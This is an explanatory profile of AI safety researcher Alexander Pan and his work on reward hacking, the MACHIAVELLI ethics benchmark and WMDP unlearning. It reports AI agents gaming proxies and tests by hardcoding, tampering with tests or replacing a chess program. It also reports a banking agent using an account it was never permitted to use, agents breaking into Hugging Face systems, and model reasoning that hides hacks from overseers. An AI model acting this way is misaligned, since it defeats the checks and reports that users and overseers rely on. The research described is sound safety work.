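# Alexander Pan: education, Berkeley doctorate and AI safety research

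## Education, advisers, funders and employers

Alexander Pan is an AI safety researcher who studied at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and wrote a doctoral dissertation in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. While finishing the dissertation, Pan worked on safety at Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Most of Pan's papers are about AI agents, which are systems that observe an environment and act in it to reach a goal. Today such an agent usually runs on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next words and can therefore write, answer questions and send commands to other software. Pan mainly studies misalignment, which Pan's dissertation, *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (2026), defines as a difference between the goal an agent pursues and the goal its operator intended.

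Misalignment often starts with the score used to train a program. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The designer has to choose how to compute the reward used in training, which is called the proxy reward. The true reward measures what the designer really wants. When the two differ, the agent can raise the proxy reward in ways that fail or harm the true aim, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes (Van Roy, 2025), explains the idea through King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly what he asked for, even when he touched his food and his daughter.

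Pan is known for testing such worries with experiments. In a 2022 paper with the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt, Pan tested how reward hacking changes as agents become more capable. Pan later built two benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks or questions for measuring and comparing AI systems) with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and then worked on LatentQA, a method for answering plain-language questions about what a language model is computing. In March 2026, Pan's home page listed four papers at ICLR and ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. One of the papers had an oral presentation. ML Anthology's publication list *Steinhardt, Jacob* adds LatentQA at ICLR 2026.

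### Caltech and the power-grid paper

Pan studied mathematics and computer science at Caltech. Pan's home page lists work there with Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor of machine learning, and Yuanyuan Shi, an electrical engineer now at UC San Diego. Pan's entry in The Org, a directory of company staff, dates the bachelor's degree to 2022.

The work with Shi led to Pan's first listed paper, presented at an ICML workshop in 2021. UC San Diego's *Learning to Run a Power Network in a Sustainable World* (2021), Shi's description of a student project, states that human operators still mostly balance supply and demand on a power grid themselves. Wind and solar power make the job harder because their output fluctuates. A public contest called Learning to Run a Power Network had produced reinforcement learning agents that could run a simulated grid quite well. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement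 Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) asked whether the winning agents would cope if someone started cutting power lines.

In the simulator, each step represents five minutes. The agent receives data on which lines are connected and how much power flows through them. It can then reroute power by switching lines inside substations, or change the output of generators. Its reward at each step is a constant minus the operating cost, which is the energy lost in the lines plus the expense of changing generator output. If there is a blackout, the reward is zero. The main test grid had 36 substations and 59 lines, which allows around 10²¹ layouts, too many for a program to check one by one.

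Pan and colleagues then trained a second agent as an attacker, whose reward was the negative of the grid operator's. Every 50 steps, the attacker could disconnect one line from a set covering about a sixth of the network. The researchers excluded any line whose loss would cause an immediate blackout, so the attacker could not win trivially. They held the operator's parameters θ fixed and searched for the attacker parameters θ′ that minimize J(θ, θ′), the operator's expected total reward.

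One contest winner, the PARL agent, ran the undisturbed grid for the full 864 steps, or three simulated days. Against the learned attacker, it lasted 7 steps on average, or about 35 minutes. A simpler attacker, which picked lines at random but favoured heavily loaded ones, needed 155 steps to black out the grid when the same agent was running it.

The attacks also carried over from one agent to another. An attacker trained against the KAIST agent, which won a different round of the contest, cut the third-placed NANYANG agent from 451 steps to 98. An attacker trained against the NANYANG agent cut it only to 186. Pan and colleagues conclude that keeping an agent's code secret is not a sufficient defence, which seems right, although their attackers could freely use the grid simulator.

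For the defence they used adversarial training, which means training the agent under attack. The full problem is to find the operator that performs best against its own worst attacker, max over θ of min over θ′ of J(θ, θ′). They solved an easier problem, in which they froze a trained attacker and improved the operator against it. The KAIST agent trained for 100 rounds without attacks and then for another 100 under attack. The table gives the average number of steps before a blackout, out of a maximum of 864.

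| Attacker during training | Test: no attack | Test: random | Test: random, favouring loaded lines | Test: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Random, favouring loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against the learned attacker improved the agent's results in every test, even on the undisturbed grid, where it no longer had any blackouts in ten scenarios. Training against random attackers did not protect it from the learned one, and average results got slightly worse. Still, under the learned attack the hardened agent lasted only 333 steps, well under half of the three days, and its score (−39) was below that of an agent that does nothing on a grid nobody is attacking (0). Pan and colleagues left alternate training of attacker and operator for later work, so the results do not show how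 the hardened agent would fare against an attacker trained to beat it. They expected the findings to hold on real grids because the test grids approach real ones in size, which is optimistic for a network of 36 substations.

The paper's comparison of two agents matters more for what Pan did next than its defence does. On the undisturbed grid, the KAIST agent scored 47.9 and the NANYANG agent 2.7, on a scale with a maximum of 100. Yet the KAIST agent did worse than the NANYANG agent under two of the three learned attackers and about as badly under the third, so its good score had hidden how brittle it was. Reward hacking can occur without an attacker like those in the grid paper, because the fault lies in the score itself.

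### Berkeley and Jacob Steinhardt

The Org lists research internships at Berkeley and at the Center for AI Safety, plus a software engineering internship at Facebook, all without dates. The Org is a thin source for this, but other evidence supports the Berkeley internship. The *Alexander Pan* page on dblp, a bibliographic index, lists *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, by Pan, Kush Bhatia and Steinhardt, at ICLR 2022, so Pan was working with Steinhardt before the doctorate began. In the dissertation's acknowledgements, Pan thanks "Kush" for support that made Pan's first project a success and opened the way to graduate school. No similar evidence supports the internship at the Center for AI Safety. The project page for *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023), one of the benchmark papers, lists Hendrycks and three co-authors at the Center and Pan at Berkeley.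 These affiliations are equally consistent with an earlier or part-time internship and with an ordinary collaboration between the two institutions.

The doctorate began in 2022, again by The Org's dating, with Steinhardt as adviser.

Steinhardt is an associate professor at Berkeley, in statistics and in electrical engineering and computer sciences. According to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025), a conference biography, Steinhardt previously completed a doctorate at Stanford under Percy Liang and held a research post at OpenAI. Steinhardt co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early and widely used list of research problems, and helped create MMLU, for years a standard exam-style benchmark for language models. Schmidt Sciences' *Jacob Steinhardt*, a profile for a fellowship that began in 2023, lists reward hacking, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and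 forecasting among Steinhardt's research interests. Pan's papers with Steinhardt fall under the first two. Steinhardt is also co-founder and chief executive of Transluce. MATS's *Jacob Steinhardt*, a mentor page from a research training programme, describes Transluce as a non-profit lab building open technology for understanding the most advanced AI systems.

Pan writes in the acknowledgements that Steinhardt patiently read through "confused brainstorming docs" and sharpened the ideas in them with criticism. The other two members of the dissertation committee were Will Fithian, a statistician, and Lijie Chen, a computer scientist and co-author of LatentQA. Pan credits Chen with the idea that allowed the LatentQA project to progress after it had stalled.

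Outside these two circles, Pan's widest collaboration is *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), a review with 42 authors. It sets out 18 unsolved problems and more than 200 research questions, each meant to be about the size of a graduate thesis. The problems concern the scientific understanding of language models, the methods for building and deploying them, and their effects on society. Pan is not listed among the fourteen major contributors or the advisers, so the review is weak evidence of Pan's own views. But its chapter on agents covers topics Pan was working on at the time, such as how goals stated in ordinary language leave a lot unspecified.

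The review also defines terms that Pan's papers depend on. It calls a system aligned if it is trying to do what a particular human intends, and safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned harm. An aligned system can still fail because it is not capable enough, or be dangerous because the person whose intentions it follows wants something dangerous. Anwar and colleagues take that person to be the model's developer, whereas Pan's dissertation takes them to be the agent's operator. If an agent misleads a company's customers at the company's request, against the wishes of the lab that built the underlying model, it is aligned by the dissertation's definition but misaligned by the review's.

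### Funding

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, provided most of the money for Pan's doctorate. Pan belongs to the 2022 class of its doctoral fellowships, which are named after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In the dissertation, Pan credits the institute with supporting the PhD in full and says this security gave room for "more creative and risky projects", but does not name them.

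OpenAI added a grant from its Superalignment programme, which it set up in 2023 to study how people might control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It thus helped pay for Pan's doctorate in AI safety, and a competitor employed Pan before the doctorate was finished. Such ties to industry are not unusual, as Anwar and colleagues note that the large majority of AI researchers take, or have taken, money from big technology companies. They add that the cost of research on language models may deepen this dependence, and that its effects on academic work should be studied.

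### xAI and a change of interests

Pan began working at xAI before finishing the PhD. In the dissertation's acknowledgements, Pan writes that Steinhardt let Pan "moonlight at xAI" in the final year, and jokes about thousands of hours in a full-time "part-time" job, presumably this one. Pan also thanks "Dan", almost certainly Hendrycks, for long video calls that shaped Pan's views on AI safety and for prompting the interest in industry. xAI makes the chatbot Grok and merged with the social network X in March 2025, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). In March 2026, according to Pan's home page, Pan was working on safety at xAI and had not yet finished the PhD. The dissertation is dated 1 May 2026, and its acknowledgements mention no later job.

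Pan's stated research interests narrowed over the course of the doctorate. As an incoming student, Pan listed alignment, adversarial robustness (how well a system holds up against deliberate attack, as in the grid paper) and anomaly detection (noticing when a system meets or does something unusual) in the Future of Life Institute fellowship biography *Alexander Pan*. The stated aim was to understand, in theory and by experiment, how machine learning systems might fail. About four years later, by March 2026, Pan's home page gave the focus as "interpretability and monitoring for AI agents".

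Some of that change reflects changes in the field. Few people were deploying language models as agents in 2022, but by 2026 it was routine, so there was much more to monitor. The description also no longer mentioned theory, or attack and defence, the subject of the grid paper. According to the 2022 biography, Pan was working on "using language to construct more resilient value functions" (a value function is an agent's estimate of how much reward lies ahead) and to control machine learning models better. LatentQA also uses plain language to control a model, but it does so by changing the model's internal computations and does not involve value functions. Any direct link between the earlier work and LatentQA is a guess.

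## Reward hacking research with Jacob Steinhardt's group

Pan was still at Caltech while working on the first reward hacking project with Bhatia and Steinhardt. Researchers had already collected many examples of agents gaming their rewards, such as an agent in the video game Pong that hit the ball back and forth instead of winning the point. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt asked more generally whether reward hacking gets worse as agents become more capable.

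### Faulty rewards in four simulated worlds

The researchers used four simulated environments. In the traffic environment, the agent controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the COVID environment, it tightens, loosens or maintains social distancing rules each day for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the glucose environment, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes. In the fourth, the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river.

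They then wrote nine proxy rewards, each with one of three faults. A misweighted proxy counts the right things but weights them wrongly. A proxy with an ontological fault uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time. A proxy with a scope fault measures only part of the area or period that matters. The table shows what happened to the true reward as the researchers gave the agents larger neural networks.

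| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Type | True reward fell | Phase transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No | No |
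| COVID | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Includes a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. It fell for three of the four ontological proxies but only one of the four misweighted ones, so measuring the wrong thing lowered the true reward more often than getting the weights wrong. Nine proxies are too few to establish a general rule, and the types overlap, since ignoring political cost is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

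The traffic agent with speed as its proxy can do damage because a stopped car counts as 0 km/h however long it waits, while its commute time keeps growing. The agent controls a car on a ramp that has to merge onto a busy highway, and merging slows the cars already there a little. In an example with invented numbers, nine cars on the highway and one on the ramp each have 5 km to go. If the ramp car merges, all ten drive at 50 km/h and arrive after 6 minutes. If it stops on the ramp, the other nine drive at 60 km/h and arrive after 5 minutes. While they are driving, the mean speed is (9 × 60 + 0) / 10 = 54 km/h, which is better than 50. But if the ramp car takes an hour to complete its trip, the mean commute is (9 × 5 + 60) / 10 = 10.5 minutes, which is much worse than 6.

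In the experiment, agents with small networks let the car merge, and agents with larger ones stopped it from merging. Pan and colleagues call this kind of switch a phase transition, because the agent's behavior changes qualitatively at a certain size and the true reward drops sharply. They found four such transitions. Extending the trend from smaller agents would have given little warning of them, so Pan and colleagues argue that extrapolation alone cannot keep AI systems safe.

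The researchers mainly measured capability by network size, varying the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also tried three other measures, each in one environment. Giving the traffic agent finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More COVID testing, which gives the agent better information, lowered the true reward slightly. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight raised both rewards at first, then lowered the true one. Larger networks had not caused this drop with the same fault in the proxy, so testing a proxy against one kind of improvement doesn't show that it is safe against others.

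Two of the five failures look less like cheating than the highway case does. The larger COVID agents tightened the rules early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Their true reward fell because it also counts the political damage from imposing rules before people can see the need. The larger glucose agents gave more insulin and reduced the patient's health risk, but at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, their treatment cost more overall, though many doctors would still prefer it. In both cases, whether the agents failed depends heavily on what the researchers chose as the true reward.

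One Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points at checkpoints, so both rewards rose. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without firing.

To check whether the proxies were simply bad ones, the researchers measured the correlation between proxy and true rewards over 30 runs, early in training and again when the agent had reached its highest proxy reward. In most cases the correlation was clearly positive and stayed high after training, although it fell somewhat, so a designer who checked a proxy this way would often have approved it. The highway agent, the paper's main illustration, was its least typical case because it was the only one with a negative correlation.

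### Polynomaly

In a real city, there may be nobody measuring the true reward, so Pan and colleagues also built Polynomaly, which tests whether a program can spot a misaligned agent without knowing that reward. The detector receives one trusted agent, which people have checked and found acceptable, and must classify other agents as acceptable or problematic. The paper's simple detectors compare how likely the trusted agent and another agent are to take each possible action in the same situations. They calculate the distance between the two sets of probabilities with a standard measure (Jensen–Shannon or Hellinger), then take the mean or range of the distances over a run.

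Each score below is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen problematic agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, misweighting | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Highway merge, scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway merge, ontological | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
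| Highway bottleneck, misweighting | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, ontological | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector did badly on at least one task, and nobody could know in advance which detector to use. The collections were small, with 10 to 23 agents each, and a single author labelled them. More fundamentally, the detectors measure difference rather than harm, so an agent that had found a better way to run the traffic would look suspicious too.

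### In-context reward hacking

The agents in the 2022 paper learned to hack their rewards during training. *Feedback Loops with LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024) examines reward hacking in deployed language models, whose parameters no longer change. Pan wrote it with Steinhardt and two labmates, Erik Jones and Meena Jagadeesan, and presented it at ICML. It became a chapter of Pan's dissertation.

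A deployed model's output changes the world, and those changes then become part of the model's input. Pan gives the example of Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that could search the web. A user got Sydney to reveal its hidden instructions and tweeted them. In a later conversation with the same user, Sydney found the tweet and became hostile.

The paper defines in-context reward hacking over a series of world states w₀, w₁, …, wₙ. R measures the goal that the user gave the model, and S measures harmful side effects that the user wants to avoid but may not have mentioned. In-context reward hacking occurs when both are higher at the end than at the start, so that R(w₀) < R(wₙ) and S(w₀) < S(wₙ). This definition is loose because it does not require the harm to have helped the model reach the goal.

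The paper describes two ways this can happen. In output-refinement, the model keeps improving what it has written. For example, an agent whose goal is Twitter engagement posts a tweet and learns whether it did better than the last one. The better tweet goes into the next prompt, and the agent tries to beat it. In one run, GPT-3.5 started with a plain announcement that Liz Truss was stepping down as British prime minister and ended with "From Leading Lady to Lamented Loser!"

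In policy-refinement, the model changes how it acts. For example, a banking agent has to pay John $332, but gets an error about insufficient funds. It tries to add $1,000 to the account and gets another error. It then lists the user's accounts, finds a second one and pays John from it, though the user never gave permission to use that account.

The researchers tested these ideas in six experiments:

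1. GPT-4 wrote texts for 80 test cases, such as engaging tweets and memorable taglines, and kept trying to outdo its previous attempt. Three judge models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2) all preferred the second attempt to the first, and scores tended to keep rising over 11 rounds.
2. GPT-4 wrote tweets about 100 news stories in the style of four news outlets. Engagement and toxicity both rose over the rounds.
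3. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worked through 144 tasks in ToolEmu, where a language model simulates banking apps and other tools. The researchers added up to three errors per task, and the agents often found a way around them.
4. In the ToolEmu runs with three errors, the agents' violations of safety constraints tended to become more severe after each error.
5. The tweet experiment with three sizes of Claude 3 (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) gave more engagement and more toxicity as the models got larger.
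6. Telling GPT-4 to write tweets that were "not toxic" reduced the rise in toxicity but did not stop it.

The tweet results are weaker than they first look. Average toxicity scores stayed between about 0.04 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the tweets became more toxic, but few can have been very toxic. GPT-3.5, not real readers, judged the engagement. In the third experiment, helpfulness is a running total, which cannot fall, so its rise shows only that agents solved some tasks despite the errors. In the fourth, violations might become more severe only because the risky steps come late in a task. A further test gives more convincing evidence. When the researchers raised the chance of an error on each call to a tool, GPT-3.5 committed more violations across the same 144 tasks.

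Pan makes three recommendations for testing models before release. Developers should run more rounds of feedback, because the rise in toxicity became statistically detectable only after several rounds. They should also simulate more kinds of feedback loop. When four GPT-4 agents competed and each saw the most engaging tweet from the previous round, engagement and toxicity rose again, so preventing an agent from rereading its own tweets would not solve the problem. Developers should also add unusual events such as tool errors. Pan acknowledges that the paper does not cover every feedback loop, that real tools may work differently from its simulated ones, and that its environments are much simpler than the real world.

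### Where reward hacking stands now

The models in these experiments are now several generations old, and reward hacking has become a practical problem. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for ways to improve their scores.

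The biggest difference from 2022 is that today's models often recognise that they are cheating. The highway agent received only the positions and speeds of nearby cars and a number to maximise, with no information that people cared about commute time, and it found its trick by trial and error. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a 2025 post, describes models that reason about how they are being scored. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes tried to win at chess by replacing the opposing chess program with a dummy. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that, without any training on the task, frontier models also scored well while neglecting hidden safety goals in simple grid worlds, although some of this behaviour came from misunderstanding.

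Ozer and Nti measured deliberate cheating directly, using 20 small programming tasks they wrote. In each task, one of the five tests contradicted the instructions, so no honest solution could pass them all. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all of them, usually by making the program fit the contradictory test. In 97% of the 467 cases of cheating, the model's reasoning identified the conflict, and in 34% it described the model's approach as a hack, hardcoding or cheating.

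These differences between models make it hard to argue that more capable models hack more. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), which cites both of Pan's papers, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues showed models examples of code that passed its tests by tampering with them. After ten examples of the trick that spread more easily, Claude Opus 4.7 copied it in 85% of its programs, the newer Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in under 1%. Most of the open-weight models hardly ever copied it, but many of them were small, and a model needs some skill to cheat in this way.

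Training against a flawed score has held up better than model size as a cause of reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review that draws no conclusion about a general effect of scale, reports exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version with extra reinforcement learning. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* used network size only as a proxy for how hard an agent could optimise, so this result fits its argument better than a simple comparison of large and small models would.

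*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) also found sudden changes in behaviour. It followed two language models as they learned to program with a reward that they could hack. For about 10 training steps, the models tried to rewrite the tests and failed. They then went back to solving the problems honestly until around step 25, when they found a way to rewrite the tests and from then on mostly hacked. A check at step 20 would have wrongly suggested that hacking was not a problem. The pattern appeared in all five repetitions for both models, but it concerns training time, so it does not confirm the 2022 result about size.

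The evidence on feedback loops is mixed. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models wrong test results while they were improving their programs. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both got worse over the rounds, and Sonnet kept getting worse. Chen and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking, but a model that spoils a correct program because of a wrong test result may simply be trusting the test. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) is the closest parallel to the tweet experiment. It found that a 7.5% gain in engagement on simulated social media came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models were told to stay truthful. However, El and Zou trained their models to win over audiences, so this is ordinary rather than in-context reward hacking.

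Pan recommended simulating loops between several agents, and these loops now look more important than they did in 2024. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test and forbade them to cheat. Among GPT-5.6 Luna agents, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test every time. Testing the other models only as single agents would have missed most of the cheating.

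Changing the prompt has worked better than the sixth experiment suggested. When Ozer and Nti added an instruction that the specification takes priority over the tests, and that reporting a conflict is acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in a total of 280 attempts. Their original prompt had told the models to follow the specification but also that the task counts as done when all tests pass, so some of the cheating was a response to contradictory instructions. The fix also requires someone to anticipate the conflict, and the user in the invoice example did not think to mention the second account.

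Unlike the highway agent, language models can give overseers reasoning in plain words, but this reasoning does not reliably reveal reward hacking. When Hu and colleagues trained four open-weight models that learned to hack their tests, the written reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of the hacks in two models and nearly all of them in the other two.

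## Benchmarks made with Dan Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety

The papers from Steinhardt's group examine how agents cause harm while raising a score. Pan also worked with Dan Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety to build benchmarks that measure how much harm agents cause and how much dangerous knowledge language models have.

Hendrycks was already working with Steinhardt at Berkeley in 2020, two years before Pan's first paper with Steinhardt appeared. Hendrycks is now the last author, usually the senior position, on most of the Center for AI Safety's recent technical papers. *CAIS AI Safety Research*, a list of the Center's papers, states that the Center focuses on large-scale risks to society and avoids research that makes AI systems safer only by making them more capable. Hendrycks and Pan later applied the same standard to their own benchmarks.

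Pan writes that much of Pan's research taste also took shape during the long calls with "Dan".

### Earlier work on machine ethics

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, with Steinhardt as last author) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples that test whether a language model can predict ordinary moral judgements. The examples cover justice, duties, virtues, well-being and common-sense morality. For instance, a model should predict that taking a penny lying in the street is usually considered fine, but taking cash from a wallet lying there is not. In the well-being task, the model gives each situation a number, and it is right about a pair if the situation people find more pleasant gets the higher number.

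The researchers kept only examples on which people largely agreed, avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing, and collected judgements only from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. ETHICS therefore tests knowledge of fairly uncontroversial norms in three countries. A model that correctly judges stealing to be wrong can still steal when stealing earns points. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, a 2021 follow-up by Hendrycks, Steinhardt and others, tested the behavior of agents instead of moral knowledge. Andy Zou, who co-wrote it, then worked with Pan on a much larger test of the same kind.

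### MACHIAVELLI

Pan, Jun Shern Chan and Zou are equal first authors of *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?*, which had an oral presentation at ICML 2023. In it, Pan and colleagues introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 human-written Choose-Your-Own-Adventure games with 572,322 scenes and 4,559 achievements. At each step, the agent reads a scene and picks an action from a list. Its choices affect which branches of the story it can reach later, and it earns points for achievements. The games focus on decisions such as whether to deceive someone, and skip details such as how to cross a room.

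Measuring harm in these games required nearly three million labels, which would have cost about $500,000 to collect from people. The researchers used GPT-4 instead. For each scene, it labelled the characters' well-being, the player's physical, financial and social impact, and 13 kinds of ethical violation. The researchers checked these labels against the combined judgement of three experts. GPT-4's labels matched the experts' judgement more closely than three crowdworkers' labels did for 16 of 18 label types.

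This is good evidence that GPT-4 labelled more accurately than the crowdworkers, but not that its labels were always right. GPT-4 also played the games as one of the agents. If it missed some kind of harm when labelling, it may well have missed it when playing too, and that harm would not have counted against it.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, explain how the three main scores work:

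- Ethical violations are the number of scenes in which the agent breaks a moral rule, for example by lying, stealing or killing.
- Disutility is the number of scenes in which the agent makes other characters worse off.
- Power is the agent's influence on the world, added up over a playthrough and averaged over k playthroughs: Power = (1/k) Σ (E_watts + E_money + E_well-being + E_influence). The four terms stand for physical energy, money, effects on others' well-being and social influence.

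Each score is a percentage of the average for an agent that chooses at random, measured over 1,000 playthroughs. GPT-4 scored 91 for killing, so it killed 91% as often as the random agent. The random agent is a low standard, because it commits murder whenever it happens to pick that option. The scores are also based on totals, so an agent that keeps its character alive for longer has more opportunities to do harm.

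The researchers trained reinforcement learning agents to earn as many points as possible. They also tested language models that had not been trained on the games, giving them only the scene, the goals and the possible actions. On the 30 games set aside for testing, the reward-trained agents broke more moral rules, did more harm to others and sought more power than an agent that chose actions at random. Pan found it hard to predict which harms a particular game and goal would produce.

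Mujtaba and colleagues repeated part of this experiment on 10 of the 30 test games, choosing those that covered the most kinds of unethical behavior. They used Llama 2 7B, a small open model, instead of GPT-4. The table shows their results, not those of the 2023 paper. Higher is better for points, and lower is better in the other columns.

| Agent | Points | Power | Disutility | Violations | Killing | Deception |
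|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward-trained | 29.7 | 164 | 177 | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| Reward-trained, with artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 | 102 | 98 |
| Llama 2 | 12.8 | 101 | 98 | 104 | 81 | 107 |
| Llama 2, with ethical prompt | 12.4 | 99 | 101 | 97 | 77 | 108 |

Mujtaba and colleagues measured ten kinds of violation, and the reward-trained agent committed more of each, from 30% more spying to 97% more trespassing. So the 2023 paper's main finding holds up well, at least within these games.

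The artificial conscience is a second model that predicts how harmful each action is. The agent normally picks actions by their Q-value, Q(s, a), its estimate of the points that will follow from action a in situation s. If the predicted harm is above a threshold γ, the conscience subtracts a penalty λ, so Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ. Suppose the Q-value is 8 for stealing a horse and 5 for buying one. If stealing is above the harm threshold and λ is 4, its Q-value falls to 4, so the agent buys the horse.

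In the repeat experiment, the agent with a conscience kept 93% of the points and did little more harm than the random agent. But the conscience is itself a proxy, and Pan's earlier work on reward hacking shows why this matters. An agent that trains against it for long enough could learn to do the kinds of harm it fails to detect. The harm scores in the table come from the game labels rather than the conscience's predictions, so in that experiment they would have included such harm if the labels covered it.

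The effect of the ethical prompt is harder to judge from the table because Llama 2 scored barely more points than the random agent. It can hardly have been pursuing the goals, so the prompt had little scheming to prevent. Pan gives a better example from the original study. In the game *Cliffhanger: Challenger of Tomorrow*, an agent with an ethical prompt identified the action that would earn the "Kill Renfrew" achievement, but chose not to take it because of its instructions.

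Pan concludes that prompts and consciences can both make agents behave better without a large loss of points. The repeat experiment supports this for the conscience but does not settle it for the prompt. The Renfrew example also shows that the game's writers built part of the conflict between points and ethics into the goals. An agent that kills when the game awards points for a killing is doing what the game rewards, rather than finding an unexpected way to cheat.

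Mujtaba and colleagues tried to steer agents without retraining them. Their method mixes the reward-trained agent's action probabilities with those of a classifier that favours harmless actions, π(a) = (1 − α)P_RL(a) + αP_attribute(a), where α sets the classifier's share. The method is more flexible because an operator can change α at any time, but it loses many more points. With α at 0.5, the agents averaged 15.6 points and lost about 80% of the original agent's lead over the random agent, compared with about 11% for the artificial conscience. With the classifier in full control, an agent steered away from killing killed half as much as the random agent, but agents controlled this way averaged only 11.9 points.

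Neither Pan's team nor Mujtaba's tested whether behavior in these games predicts behavior elsewhere. The reward-trained agents can only play text games, so the question applies only to language models. A model may play a villain in a story but be unwilling to defraud a customer, or it may behave well in an obvious moral test and badly in routine work. MACHIAVELLI is therefore better evidence of what training on points alone teaches an agent than of how safe a particular language model would be in an office. The Center has since built tests that are closer to real work, including *CheatBench*, from September 2026, which gives agents hard assignments in areas such as mathematics, coding and office work, and measures how often they cheat.

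### WMDP and unlearning

An AI system can also be dangerous because it does what a malicious user wants. The Center worked with the data company Scale AI on a benchmark for this risk, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), presented at ICML 2024. Nathaniel Li and Pan are its first co-authors. In his dissertation, Pan thanks "Nat" for managing more than fifty collaborators.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about biology, chemistry and computer security. The set cost more than $200,000 to develop. Because a public test of weapons knowledge could help attackers, the questions cover knowledge that precedes dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms part of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed any questions it considered sensitive.

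The team removed 122 sensitive biology questions from the public set and used them as a private test. Models scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for the sensitive ones. The team notes that a low score probably means a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score is weaker evidence that it could help, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

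The Center's list describes an early version with 4,157 questions and an unlearning method called CUT. The later version has 3,668 questions and a method called RMU. Both methods change the numbers a model computes internally, called activations, when it processes hazardous text, and try to preserve them when it processes harmless text. The formulas and scores below are for CUT.

The approach draws on *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on understanding and steering models through their activations. Pan is one of its 21 authors. To find a direction in which to push the activations, CUT compares them when a prompt calls the model a novice in some subject and when it calls the model an expert. The difference, h, points from expert towards novice. CUT then trains a copy of the model to reduce the sum of two losses:

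- L_forget = E‖M_new(x_f) − (M_old(x_f) + c·h)‖²
- L_retain = E‖M_new(x_r) − M_old(x_r)‖²
- L = L_forget + α·L_retain

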